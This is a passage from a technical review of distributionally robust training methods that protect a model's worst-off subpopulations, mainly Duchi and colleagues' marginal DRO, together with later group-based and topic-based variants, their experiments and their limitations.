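The first class that Duchi and colleagues consider uses a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Its norm ‖h‖_K is large for functions that are large or change abruptly. The class is a ball in this space:

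{h : ‖h‖_K ≤ R and 0 ≤ h(x) ≤ 1 for all x}.

The method suits subpopulations whose weights vary gradually over the inputs, as measured by the kernel norm. The weights that attain I_α usually jump from 0 to 1 at the border of the worst group, and a sum of Gaussian bumps can approximate a jump only if its norm is large. For a fixed R, the method therefore estimates the worst loss over gradually varying weights, which is a lower bound on I_α.

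The second class consists of bounded Hölder functions:

{h : 0 ≤ h(x) ≤ 1 and |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (L‖x − x′‖)^(p−1) for all x, x′},

where 1 < p ≤ 2. With p = 2 these are the Lipschitz functions, whose slope is at most L. If L = 10, the weight can go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 but no less. The assumption is that nearby inputs belong to the protected group to a similar degree. This holds, for instance, when the logarithms of the densities of P_X and Q₀ both have slopes of at most L₀. Then α · dQ₀/dP_X has a slope of at most 2L₀. (Duchi and colleagues' version omits the factor of 2.)

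For a fixed L, this class also gives a lower bound on I_α, and in the population that bound rises to I_α as L grows. In a sample, L cannot grow too fast, because once all the inputs are more than 1/L apart, the restriction has no effect and the estimate equals the joint value.

The third class starts from an upper bound. As in the earlier formula for a Rényi ball, Duchi and colleagues replace the mean of (μ(X) − η)₊ with its L^p norm, which is at least as large. The norm has a variational form of its own:

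(E[(μ(X) − η)₊^p])^(1/p) = sup { E[h(X)(ℓ − η)] : h ≥ 0, E[h(X)^q] ≤ 1 }, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The weights no longer have a maximum of 1, and the best ones are proportional to (μ(x) − η)₊^(p−1). With p = 2, they rise in a straight line with the excess of the conditional risk over η, so they have no jump unless the conditional risk has one. If the slope of the conditional risk is at most L, the best weights satisfy

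|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (L‖x − x′‖)^(p−1)/ε,

provided that the L^p norm is at least ε^(q−1). If the norm is smaller than that, it adds little to the objective when ε is small. Adding this condition to the supremum gives the L^p-bounded Hölder class.

The smoothness assumption here applies to the model's conditional risk, whereas the bounded Hölder class requires the subpopulations to be smooth. If the assumption holds and the constants are right, the restriction barely lowers the value, and the method estimates the worst-case loss over the Rényi ball, which is an upper bound on I_α. If L/ε is too small, the restricted value can fall below this bound and even below I_α.

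An analyst who knows the direction of a likely shift does not need to assume smoothness. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) instead requires the density ratio to be monotone. For example, a hospital may expect its patients to become older but not know by how much. If the weights can only rise with age, then in a sample of 1,000 patients with α = 0.2, the smallest group the search can select is the oldest 200. Averaging over 200 patients removes much of the label noise, but the constraint leaves a difficult group in the middle of the age range unprotected.

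### A simulated comparison

Duchi and colleagues had little theoretical reason to prefer one class to another, so they compared all three in a simulation. They extended the toy regression, in which 15% of the inputs are negative and noise-free, with coordinates that don't affect the label. The model is linear and the loss is the absolute error. For each method they searched over smoothness constants or kernel widths spanning four orders of magnitude. They then measured the excess loss, which is the fitted model's worst-case subpopulation loss minus the lowest value any linear model can reach.

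The first experiment used 5,000 samples and α = 0.15, with the number of dimensions increasing from 2 to 50. The kernel method's performance fell least as the number of dimensions grew, but both Hölder methods had lower excess losses overall. The kernel method's higher losses are unsurprising, since the ideal weights have a jump.

The Hölder methods perform poorly in high dimensions because they depend on distances between inputs. In one dimension, 5,000 inputs spread over the interval from −1 to 1 lie about 0.0004 apart on average. In 50 dimensions, the typical distance between two inputs is about 5.8, most of it from irrelevant coordinates. With p = 2, the bounded Hölder condition restricts the weights of such a pair only if L is below 1/5.8, or about 0.17. With L that small, h can change by at most 0.34 as the relevant coordinate goes from −1 to 1, which is too little to separate the minority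 from the majority.

The second experiment was one-dimensional. In *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong show results for sample sizes from 50 to 2,000. When training and testing both used α = 0.15, the excess loss of both Hölder methods became negligible as the sample grew, while the kernel method's stayed high. They then tested the same models on the worst 5% of the population, where only the L^p method still gave reasonable results.

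Much of this difference comes from the objectives themselves. With unlimited data and no smoothness restriction, calculations from the formula for the data give these slopes and excess losses, taking p = 2 for the L^p bound:

| Objective minimized | Slope | Excess loss, worst 15% | Excess loss, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Input-only value, α = 0.15 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.08 |
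| L² bound, α = 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Even a perfect estimate of the input-only value at α = 0.15 leads to a model that is 0.08 worse than necessary on the worst 5%. The L² bound does better there because its ball contains every subpopulation of proportion 0.15² (about 2%) or more. Without smoothing, this extra caution means it does no better than ERM on the worst 15%. The L^p method did well on the worst 15% in the simulation, which suggests that tuning the smoothness constant made up for much of the caution, since tuning can move the solution back towards ERM.

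So a method does well in the mismatch experiment mainly by protecting groups smaller than the stated minimum. That protection is useful when the analyst is unsure of α, but the experiment does not show that the L^p class estimates the input-only value more accurately. The simulation also violates the smoothness assumption behind that class. Noise begins abruptly at zero, so for any slope the conditional risk jumps there from 0 to about 0.80. The L^p method therefore did well in this example without a smooth conditional risk, and Duchi and colleagues chose it for the training procedure they then analyzed.

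## Training a model against its worst subpopulation of inputs

Training a model with the L^p method requires finding both the weights under which a given model does worst and the model that does best against such weights. Duchi and colleagues rewrite the search over weights as a minimization, so a single optimizer can do both at once.

### The procedure

1. Choose the minimum proportion α, a power p between 1 and 2, and a ratio L/ε that limits how quickly the weights can change from one input to the next.
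2. Compute the distance between every pair of training inputs.
3. Minimize the objective below over the model θ, the threshold η and an n-by-n matrix B of nonnegative numbers.
4. Repeat for other values of L/ε, and keep the model with the lowest estimated worst-case loss on held-out data.

With p = 2, which Duchi and colleagues use on all their real datasets, the objective is

η + (1/α) { √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η)₊² ] + (L/(εn²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ Bᵢⱼ },

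where ℓᵢ is short for ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). For other values of p, the square and the square root become a power p and a p-th root, and L‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ becomes (L‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)^(p−1). (Duchi and colleagues also multiply the first sum by p − 1. A correct derivation does not produce this factor, but it equals 1 at p = 2.) In the version they analyze, the expression in braces also has a floor of ε^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

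The matrix B comes from the smoothness condition on the weights. With p = 2, the weights of two inputs may differ by at most L/ε times the distance between them. Each ordered pair of training cases has one such limit, and Bᵢⱼ is its Lagrange multiplier. If the loss is convex in θ, as the absolute and logistic losses are for linear models, then the whole objective is convex in θ, η and B together, so any local minimum is a global one. Duchi and colleagues use subgradient descent, and they note in an earlier version of the paper that at p = 2 the problem is also a second-order cone program, a standard type that existing solvers handle.

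### Moving loss between nearby inputs

Duchi and colleagues interpret B as a plan for transporting loss. A positive Bᵢⱼ moves Bᵢⱼ/n of loss from case i to case j, with a penalty proportional to the distance between their inputs. The first term counts only the loss that remains above η after these moves.

Suppose two cases have the same input and losses of 8 and 0, while two others share a distant input and each have a loss of 5. The joint set would put the most weight on the case with a loss of 8. But moving 4 units of loss from that case to the other one with the same input (B₁₂ = 16 in the formula, with n = 4) incurs no penalty, because the distance between them is zero. The losses become 4, 4, 5 and 5, so the worst input is now the second one, which has the higher average loss. Identical inputs therefore work as repeated labels, and nearby inputs do the same with a small penalty.

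The optimizer stops moving loss when the cost outweighs the gain. Let eᵢ be the excess of case i over η after the moves, and let s be the root mean square of these excesses. Moving a small amount t from case i to case j lowers the first term by (eᵢ − eⱼ)t/(ns) and costs (L/ε)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖t/n. At the optimum, therefore,

(eᵢ − eⱼ)/s ≤ (L/ε)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair.

This is the smoothness condition again, and the numbers eᵢ/s are the worst-case weights. Dividing them by α gives density ratios, so an analyst can see which inputs get more weight under the worst-case distribution.

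When L = 0, the method is ERM, because moving loss carries no penalty, so every case can end up with the average loss and the best η equals that average. As L grows without limit, the method becomes joint DRO with an L^p norm in its dual, because the growing penalty drives B to 0 except between identical inputs. Intermediate values of L average losses over neighborhoods whose size depends on L/ε. Since the method uses distances, the result also depends on the units of each input variable.

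### How much data the guarantee requires

Duchi and colleagues assume that losses lie between 0 and M, that inputs and labels come from bounded regions, and that the loss and the conditional risk have slopes of at most L for every model. Let R* be the lowest L^p bound that any model in the class could reach with unlimited data. With high probability, the trained model's worst-case subpopulation loss is then at most

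R* + ε^(q−1)/α + (a term of order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)))/α,

where d is the number of input dimensions.

The last term shrinks very slowly. With p = 2 and d = 10 it is of order n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as much data. Halving an error of order 1/√n takes only four times as much. With d = 50, halving the last term takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much data. The slow rate comes from the proof, which compares the sample with the population by their Wasserstein distance. In many dimensions, even a large sample leaves most of the space far from any sampled point, so the distance stays large.

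The other two terms do not shrink with n. A smaller ε reduces the middle term but increases the last term, whose constant contains ε^(−q). R* is the lowest value of an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it can exceed the lowest worst-case loss itself. A value of p closer to 1 brings the two closer together but slows the convergence further. With p = 1.5 and d = 10, halving the last term takes about four million times as much data.

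Duchi and colleagues also prove a one-sided result with a much better rate. Their estimate is an upper bound on the L^p norm it approximates, up to an error of order n^(−1/4). Halving this error takes 16 times as much data, regardless of dimension. The slow rate applies only to the guarantee that the estimate is not much too high. With sparse data it often will be too high, because label noise doesn't average out at points without near neighbors.

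They conjecture that this asymmetry explains why the method works better in practice than its guarantee suggests. The asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the joint objective is also an upper bound and its estimate converges at 1/√n, yet it usually leads to worse models in their experiments. An upper bound helps training only if it ranks models correctly. Tuning probably also contributes, because varying L/ε moves the method between ERM and joint DRO, so a value chosen well on held-out data should rarely do much worse than the better of the two.

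### Simulations in 1, 10 and 50 dimensions

Duchi and colleagues tested the method on the toy regression with up to 49 irrelevant coordinates added. They trained linear models with α = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs. They tuned L/ε on 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each, which is far more label information than most analysts have.

In 1 and 10 dimensions, marginal DRO was substantially better than ERM and joint DRO with as few as 500 training points. In 50 dimensions it improved more slowly and did worse than joint DRO with 100 points, but it beat both alternatives with more than 1,000. The theorem alone gives no reason to expect useful results from 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, but this problem was easier than the hardest ones the theorem covers, because the model was linear and only one of the 50 coordinates affected the label. Of the values of p tested, 2 worked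 best in every dimension.

The experiment on sensitivity to α used models trained with α = 0.3, when the true minority share was 0.15, and varied the size of the test group. Marginal DRO's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an "oracle" at every size, while ERM and joint DRO did much worse on small groups. The L² bound helps here, since its ball at α = 0.3 contains every subpopulation of 9% or more. But the experiment didn't vary the α used in training, so it doesn't show how that choice affects the fitted model.

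The comparison with the oracle is also hard to interpret. Duchi and colleagues define the oracle as the model that minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses. For the one-dimensional data, that model has a slope of about 0.63, close to ERM's 0.66, so it should do nearly as badly as ERM on small groups. The large gap they report suggests they used an oracle with a slope closer to 0.

Marginal DRO beat joint DRO for values of L/ε spanning several orders of magnitude, so the exact value matters little in this example, as long as it is far enough from both extremes.

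### Word similarity

The first real dataset has 13 similarity ratings, from 0 to 10, for each pair of words. Duchi and colleagues represented each pair by the difference between the two words' vectors in GloVe, a set of word representations learned from text. They fitted a quadratic model to 1,989 individual ratings with the absolute loss and α = 0.3. They tested it on 246 averaged ratings, according to the earlier version of the paper.

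All the methods had low average error, but ERM's predictions were close to random on about the worst 5% of the test pairs. Joint DRO cut the error there by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. This is marginal DRO's clearest gain over both alternatives on real data, although the worst 5% is only about 12 of the 246 word pairs.

This result may not carry over to data with one label per input. The number 1,989 is 13 × 153, which suggests that the training data held all 13 ratings for each of 153 pairs. If so, the method could use repeated labels even though Duchi and colleagues ignored this structure when they trained the models, because ratings of the same pair have identical inputs and B can average them without penalty.

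### Red and white wine

The second dataset records each wine's chemical properties and a subjective quality score. Duchi and colleagues trained linear models on 1,500 red wines with α = 0.15 and tested them on all the white wines. Marginal DRO had lower losses than ERM and joint DRO at every test group size, for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300.

The guarantee does not cover this case, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and the relation between chemistry and quality may differ between the two. Because each wine has only one score, Duchi and colleagues also had to measure performance by the joint value on white wines, which includes label noise. Marginal DRO did better even on average across all white wines, so the gain may come mostly from fitting the red wines less closely, as other forms of regularization do.

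### Predicting re-offending

The COMPAS experiment has the most detailed results, and in it joint DRO did worse than ERM. Duchi and colleagues used the logistic loss and α = 0.4 on 100 random 70/30 train-test splits. The features included the demographic attributes. Each error rate below is for the worse-off of the two groups that an attribute defines.

The first row below gives ERM's error rates in percent, and the other rows give differences from ERM in percentage points. The rows for L = 100, 50 and 10 come from the earlier version by Duchi and colleagues.

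| Method | Old | Young | Black | Hispanic | Other race | Female | Misdemeanor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.7 | 44.6 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| Joint, p = 2 | +10.0 | +4.0 | +9.7 | +9.6 | +10.9 | +9.2 | +9.0 |
| Joint, p = 1 | +5.8 | +1.2 | +5.2 | +7.4 | +6.6 | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Marginal, L = 100 | +8.2 | +2.7 | +7.1 | +8.0 | +10.1 | +7.8 | +7.3 |
| Marginal, L = 50 | +3.9 | +0.1 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +4.3 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
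| Marginal, L = 10 | +1.0 | −2.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Marginal, L = 0.01 | −0.7 | +1.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Marginal, L = 0.001 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −1.8 |

The margins of error for marginal DRO with L of 10 or less are between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

Duchi and colleagues recommend the two smallest values of L. They write that these values reduce errors by 1–2% across various groups, and that the largest reduction, 3%, is in the split between young and old. The table does not support the second claim. With these values, the error rises by 1.4 or 0.4 points in the "young" column and falls by only about 1 point in the "old" column. The largest reduction, 2.6 points, is in the "other race" column.

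This matters because the "young" column has by far the highest error under ERM, and a method that protects the worst-off group should improve it first. Only L = 10 reduces that error, from 44.6% to 42.4%, and it leaves the other columns unchanged within their margins of error. This is the desired pattern, but the final version of the paper omits that row.

The gains at the smallest values of L also probably do not come from robustness. If L in this table stands for the ratio L/ε, as in the other experiments, then at L = 0.001 the density ratios of two people at distance 3 can differ by at most 0.001 × 3/0.4 = 0.0075. An uncertainty set this small contains only distributions very close to the training distribution, so the fitted model should be nearly the same as ERM's. The improvement should also shrink as L approaches 0, but in the table it is slightly larger at 0.001 than at 0.01. A difference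 in how the optimizer ran, such as stopping before it had converged, is a more likely cause.

The comparison with joint DRO is firmer, since the error rises steadily towards joint DRO's as L increases from 10 to 100. But Duchi and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty, which keeps coefficients small, for ERM and used it for every method. Joint DRO might have done better with a penalty tuned for it.

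### Signs of failure and tuning without repeated labels

When L/ε is poorly chosen, marginal DRO usually gives almost the same model as ERM or joint DRO. If the model is close to ERM's, L/ε may be too small. The losses after transport are then nearly equal, and the density ratios are all close to 1. If the model is close to joint DRO's, L/ε may be too large, or the inputs may be too far apart for useful averaging. Most entries of B are then close to zero, and the weights follow individual losses even among neighboring inputs.

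Sometimes the validation loss hardly changes over the range of L/ε. This may be because the model class contains one model that is nearly best at every input, in which case ERM is good enough. A flexible model may also have fitted every training label, leaving no losses to reweight, or the validation estimate may be too noisy to separate the candidates. Comparing ERM with joint DRO helps tell these cases apart. If their models make clearly different predictions but have similar validation losses, the validation estimate is probably too noisy.

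The usual validation loss is also the wrong criterion for choosing L/ε. Average loss favors ERM, and the worst individual losses favor joint DRO. With repeated labels, the analyst can use the replicate estimator on held-out data, as Duchi and colleagues did for the simulations and the word ratings. For the wine and COMPAS data, they reported results for several values of L/ε.

With one label per input, the analyst can instead use the estimator of Li and colleagues, which fits a separate regression to predict the held-out loss from the inputs and then estimates the CVaR of the predicted conditional risk. If the validation data include labels for some relevant groups, the analyst can also check the error rates, but only for those groups.

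Held-out data can reveal whether the weights have fitted label noise. Each held-out case gets the density ratio of the nearest training input, and the ratios are rescaled to average 1 and used to weight the held-out losses. If the worst-case loss was 0.5 in training but the weighted held-out loss is 0.3, the same as the unweighted average, then the training inputs that looked worst mostly had high losses by chance. A smaller L/ε would reduce this problem by averaging over more neighbors.

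### The cost of comparing every pair

The matrix B has n² entries. With 5,000 training points, it has 25 million entries and takes up 200 megabytes at 8 bytes each. The distances take up another 200 megabytes. With 100,000 points, B alone takes up 80 gigabytes. Li and colleagues call the procedure "often prohibitively expensive" for this reason. They add that training against the conditional risk does not scale to deep networks, which can overfit the training data. They evaluate already trained models instead.

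The other two weight classes that Duchi and colleagues considered have this problem too. The bounded Hölder class needs the same matrix. The kernel class adds only n variables to the optimization, but it still requires computing the similarity of every pair of inputs.

Ordinary training computes each gradient from a small random batch to save computation. This works poorly here because a batch contains few near neighbors. In one dimension, neighboring points in a batch of 100 from 5,000 are 50 times as far apart as in the full sample. Less loss moves between them, so the objective computed on the batch is closer to the joint value.

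Sampling is easier to correct for with joint sets. Taking the worst case over distributions also biases their batch gradients, but *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives methods for convex losses in which the number of gradient evaluations does not depend on the sample size or the dimension. However, an analyst who switches to a joint set for speed is again selecting cases by their labels.

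The full matrix is often unnecessary. With p = 2 and a single input variable, moving loss along a chain of neighbors incurs the same penalty as moving it directly, so entries for adjacent points are enough. For 5,000 points, this reduces the matrix from 25 million entries to about 10,000. In more dimensions, allowing moves only between each point and its 20 nearest neighbors leaves 100,000 entries. This approximation is conservative because removing options from a minimization cannot lower its value, so the result lies between the full objective and the joint one.

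Software has also made the method much faster for linear models. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library that includes marginal DRO. With 1,000 samples, the library's version took 0.14 seconds, compared with about 41 seconds for a straightforward implementation. With 10,000 samples, it took 2.7 seconds, compared with more than two hours. The faster version handles constraints in batches and uses approximations, so part of the gain comes from solving a slightly different problem. The library's neural-network methods cover only classical Wasserstein and f-divergence sets, not marginal DRO.

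### Keeping every feature that a shift might require

Later work on covariate shift has used worst-case sets for other training decisions. Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, consider a manufacturer that must decide which sensors to build into a device. Each buyer will later refit a linear model to local conditions using only those sensors. The manufacturer wants to drop a sensor only if no buyer would ever use it.

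The buyers' models have an L1 penalty λ, which sets many coefficients exactly to zero. Training case i has weight wᵢ, and the set of possible shifts is

{w : 1 − δ ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 + δ for all i, and Σᵢ wᵢ = n}.

For any weights wᵢ, the coefficient of feature j is zero if |Σᵢ wᵢuᵢxᵢⱼ| < λ, where the uᵢ solve the dual of the fitting problem. With squared error, uᵢ is proportional to the residual of case i, so the coefficient is zero when feature j is too weakly related to the residuals.

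Refitting the model for infinitely many weightings is impossible, so Hanada and colleagues fit it once with equal weights and then bound how far the solution can move under any weights in the set. If the sum for feature j stays below λ even in the worst case, the manufacturer can drop the sensor. The rule may keep some useless sensors, but it never removes one that a model refitted with weights from the set would use. Checking all d features takes time proportional to dn log n, far less than solving for an n-by-n matrix when d is much smaller than n.

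Hanada and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets with between 62 and 52,397 cases. They could remove more features when the shift was smaller and the penalty stronger. But they tested only tiny shifts, limiting the total change in weight, Σᵢ|wᵢ − 1|, to at most 1, which makes δ about 1/n. No weight could change by more than about 1.6% in the smallest dataset, or about 0.002% in the largest. Protecting every subpopulation that makes up a fifth of the population requires weights of up to 5. The safety guarantee holds for any δ below 1, but the experiments don't show whether the rule could still remove many features under a shift large enough to matter to a minority.

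*Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift* (2025) selects training cases instead of features. For binary classifiers, the goal is a small subset that keeps an upper bound on the validation error low under the worst covariate shift. The weights that represent the shift can be anywhere within a fixed distance of equal weights.

Both methods let each training case have its own weight, with no smoothness condition. When all the inputs in a sample differ, the resulting set of allowed weights is in practice a joint set. For sensor selection, this only means that the manufacturer keeps more sensors than necessary, but for methods that minimize a worst-case error, it brings back the pessimism that input-only sets are meant to remove.

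### Using a pretrained model's label probabilities

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts a network pretrained on many tables of data, and avoids the n-by-n matrix. The network predicts a new case by comparing it with labeled examples supplied as context. The adaptation changes only how much attention the network gives each example. For TabPFN-3, one such network, this means training 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total.

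One of the two versions uses an uncertainty set with separate limits on inputs and labels. Each input may move a distance of at most ε₁. The distribution of labels given inputs is a mixture of the pretrained network's predictions, each based on a different part of the training data. A second constant, ε₂, limits how far the mixture weights may be from equal. When ε₂ = 0, the distribution of labels given inputs is fixed, so only the inputs can shift.

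This helps with the shortage of labels because the network supplies a full set of label probabilities at each input, so training no longer depends on a single recorded label. But any error in those probabilities goes directly into the objective. The limit on movement also excludes most subpopulation shifts. If 10% of patients are over 80 and the rest are under 50, raising the older group's share to half would require moving many inputs by more than 30 years. When ε₁ is small, protecting against such a shift requires varying the label mixture, which an input-only set does not allow.

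The second version clusters the training cases into a limited number of groups and trains against the worst of them, without using an input-only set. The results are still encouraging for the broader problem. In a simulation where two of four groups made up 90% of the training data, the unadapted network had an average accuracy of about 66% across the groups but only about 31% on the worst one. On five benchmark datasets, both versions had substantially higher average accuracy on the worst group than the unadapted network and the other robust methods tested without true group labels.

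## Training with a limited number of hidden groups

Training is much simpler if the population consists of a few groups whose proportions may change but the distribution within each group stays fixed. The method then needs only an average loss for each group, not a conditional risk at every input.

Let z be the group that a case belongs to, p(z) the group's share of the training population, and w(z) the factor by which a shift raises or lowers that share. The shifted distribution is

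Q(x, y) = Σ_z p(z) w(z) P(x, y | z),

and the expected loss under it is Σ_z p(z) w(z) R_z, where R_z is the average loss in group z. As with the five locations earlier, one label per input is enough to estimate R_z. With 0-1 loss and 400 cases in a group, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, whether the inputs have one dimension or fifty. The method needs no distances between inputs and no smoothness condition.

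In return, nothing within a group may change, such as the ages of one hospital's patients. In another respect the assumption is weaker than covariate shift, because the distribution of labels given inputs may change through the mix of groups:

Q(y | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) P(y | x, z), where q(z | x) is proportional to w(z) p(z | x).

Suppose at some input, 80% of cases come from group A, where the label is 1 with probability 0.9, and 20% come from group B, where that probability is 0.3. Overall, the label is 1 in 78% of cases. If a shift multiplies A's share by 0.625 and B's by 2.5, the two groups become equally common at this input, and the label is 1 in only 60% of cases. Any mix of the two groups keeps this percentage between 30% and 90%. If the input determines the group, or if both groups have the same label probabilities at every input, the shift is an ordinary covariate shift.

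### A structured objective for known groups

Hu and colleagues, who had shown that joint sets can rank classifiers by average error alone, proposed this kind of set as a remedy. The user assigns each training case to a group, based on what seems likely to change together, such as the class label or the place of collection. With n_s cases in group s and an average loss of R_s there, the objective is

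minimize over θ, maximize over w: Σ_s (n_s/n) w_s R_s(θ),

where the weights are nonnegative, Σ_s (n_s/n) w_s = 1, and Σ_s (n_s/n) f(w_s) ≤ δ. As in the joint version, f is convex and δ limits the shift.

Each training step computes the group losses, finds the worst weights for them, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss with those weights held constant. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weights are proportional to exp(R_s/γ), and a binary search finds the γ that exactly uses up δ. For f(t) = (t − 1)², there is a direct formula as long as it gives no negative weights:

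w_s = 1 + √δ (R_s − R)/σ,

where R is the average loss and σ is the standard deviation of the group losses, weighted by group size. The worst-case loss is then R + √δ σ. Take the earlier model that errs on 25% of group A and 40% of group B, with A making up 80% of the population. Its average error is 0.28 and σ is 0.06, so with δ = 0.5 its worst-case error is 0.32. The model with an error of 0.30 in both groups stays at 0.30 and ranks first, as it did under the input-only set. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating R and σ by cross-validation and choosing δ according to how much average error one would accept for a smaller σ.

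Hu and colleagues prove that for models linear in their parameters, under mild conditions, both the parameters and the worst-case loss converge at a rate of n^(−1/4). This rate does not depend on the number of input dimensions, unlike the rate in marginal DRO's guarantee. The search for the worst weights causes the slow rate, and they note that a specific choice of f may allow the usual n^(−1/2).

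Their experiments used linear classifiers and the Kullback–Leibler divergence with δ = 0.5. This allows only moderate shifts, since a group can become the whole population only if it already makes up at least 61% of it. In eight comparisons the groups were the class labels. In four others, Hu and colleagues merged classes, such as the ten handwritten digits, into fewer classes and used the original ones as groups. These are some of the error rates in percent, averaged over 50 train-test splits:

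| Dataset and groups | Average, ERM | Average, structured | Worst case, ERM | Worst case, joint | Worst case, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Blood, classes | 22.4 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Satellite images, subclasses | 36.4 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letters, subclasses | 17.5 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| Digits, subclasses | 13.3 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

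The structured method had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons and a higher average error in 11. Joint DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM in only two. The size of the trade-off varied a lot. On the letters, the structured method's average error nearly doubled while its worst-case error fell by nine points. The worst case was measured over the same set that the method trained against, using known groups, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform on groups that nobody has identified.

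### Inferring topics for a language model

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, inferred the groups from the data. They observed that adding unrelated text to the training data can make a language model worse, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better). A model trained on restaurant reviews from Yelp had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When only 10% of the training sentences came from reviews and the rest came from news, the perplexity rose to 43.

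To find groups, Oren and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that learns topics from the words that tend to occur together. They set the number of topics to 10 and put each sentence in its most probable one. Their method, topic CVaR, solves

minimize over θ, maximize over q: Σ_z q(z) (R_z(θ) − H_z), with q(z) ≤ p(z)/α,

where q(z) is a topic's new share, R_z is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to sentences on that topic, and H_z is the lowest value any model could reach. The difference is a regret, so a topic doesn't get extra weight just because its sentences are hard to predict. Oren and colleagues estimated H_z with a simple model for each topic that predicts each word from the one before. An error in H_z does no harm if it is the same for every topic.

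If reviews and news have no sentences in common, a fully flexible model trained by ERM on the mixture with 10% reviews assigns reviews a total probability of 0.1. Its regret is log 10, or 2.3, on a review and 0.11 on a news sentence. A model trained with topic CVaR at α = 0.1 assigns half the probability to each topic, so its regret is 0.69 on both.

The training algorithm keeps a running average of each topic's regret and gives the topics with the highest averages as much weight as the limit allows. Suppose three topics have shares of 10%, 20% and 70% and average regrets of 60, 40 and 30. With α = 0.2, the first topic gets its maximum new share of 50%, the second gets the other 50%, and the third gets none. The algorithm then multiplies each sentence's gradient by its topic's ratio of new to original share, q(z)/p(z), which is 5, 2.5 or 0. For stability, Oren and colleagues kept this ratio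 at 0.1 or more and never set α below 0.2.

On the 10% mixture, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, about half of the increase caused by the news data. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When the training data contained only reviews, keeping α at 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points.

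Grouping sentences by topic beats CVaR over individual sentences by a much wider margin. With α = 0.2, the sentence-level method's perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. Oren and colleagues explain that the worst fifth of sentences can consist entirely of garbled ones that resemble no real source of text. Grouping removes this problem because each topic also contains ordinary sentences. The test favored grouping, though, because reviews and news differ so much in vocabulary that a topic model can easily separate them.

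### Groups that are wrong or too coarse

A group's average error rate can hide a minority with a much higher one. If 100 of a group's 1,000 cases have an error rate of 60% and the other 900 have 5%, the group's error rate is 10.5%, so training against the worst group may never give those 100 cases more weight.

Reweighting may also be unable to remove a misleading pattern. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example with a label y and an irrelevant attribute s, such as the background of a photograph. In group 1, y is always 1 when s = 1 and is evenly split when s = 0. In group 2, y is always 0 when s = 0 and is evenly split when s = 1. Suppose both values of s are equally common in each group, and group 1 has weight q. Then

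P(y = 1 | s = 1) = (1 + q)/2 and P(y = 1 | s = 0) = q/2.

The difference is one half for every q, so reweighting the groups does not change how predictive s is. All the cases that contradict the pattern at s = 1 are in group 2, but giving that group more weight also gives more weight to its cases that support the pattern at s = 0.

Zhou and colleagues respond by weighting cases within groups as well as the groups themselves. On one image task and two language tasks, their method was more robust than ERM and group DRO, the common method that minimizes the worst group's loss. But the extra weights depend on individual losses, so label noise can influence them again.

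Another response is to look for finer groups. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, motivated partly by the pneumothorax films without chest drains, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) train a network with ERM, cluster its internal features within each class, and then train a new network to minimize the loss on the worst cluster. They use these features because the network must be equally accurate on two subclasses with identical feature distributions. If its accuracy differs between subclasses, their features must differ too, though a clustering algorithm may still not find the difference.

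On four image tasks, the method cut the average error on the worst subclass by 22%. Group DRO with the true subclass labels cut it by 51%, so more than half of the possible gain was lost to imperfect clusters. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare subclasses that need protection. Using many clusters created spurious ones, which made the estimated worst-case loss unstable and too high. With one case per cluster, any limit on the weights applies to individual losses, and the method becomes joint DRO. The number of groups therefore plays much the same role as the smoothness constant in marginal DRO.

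### Uncertain group membership

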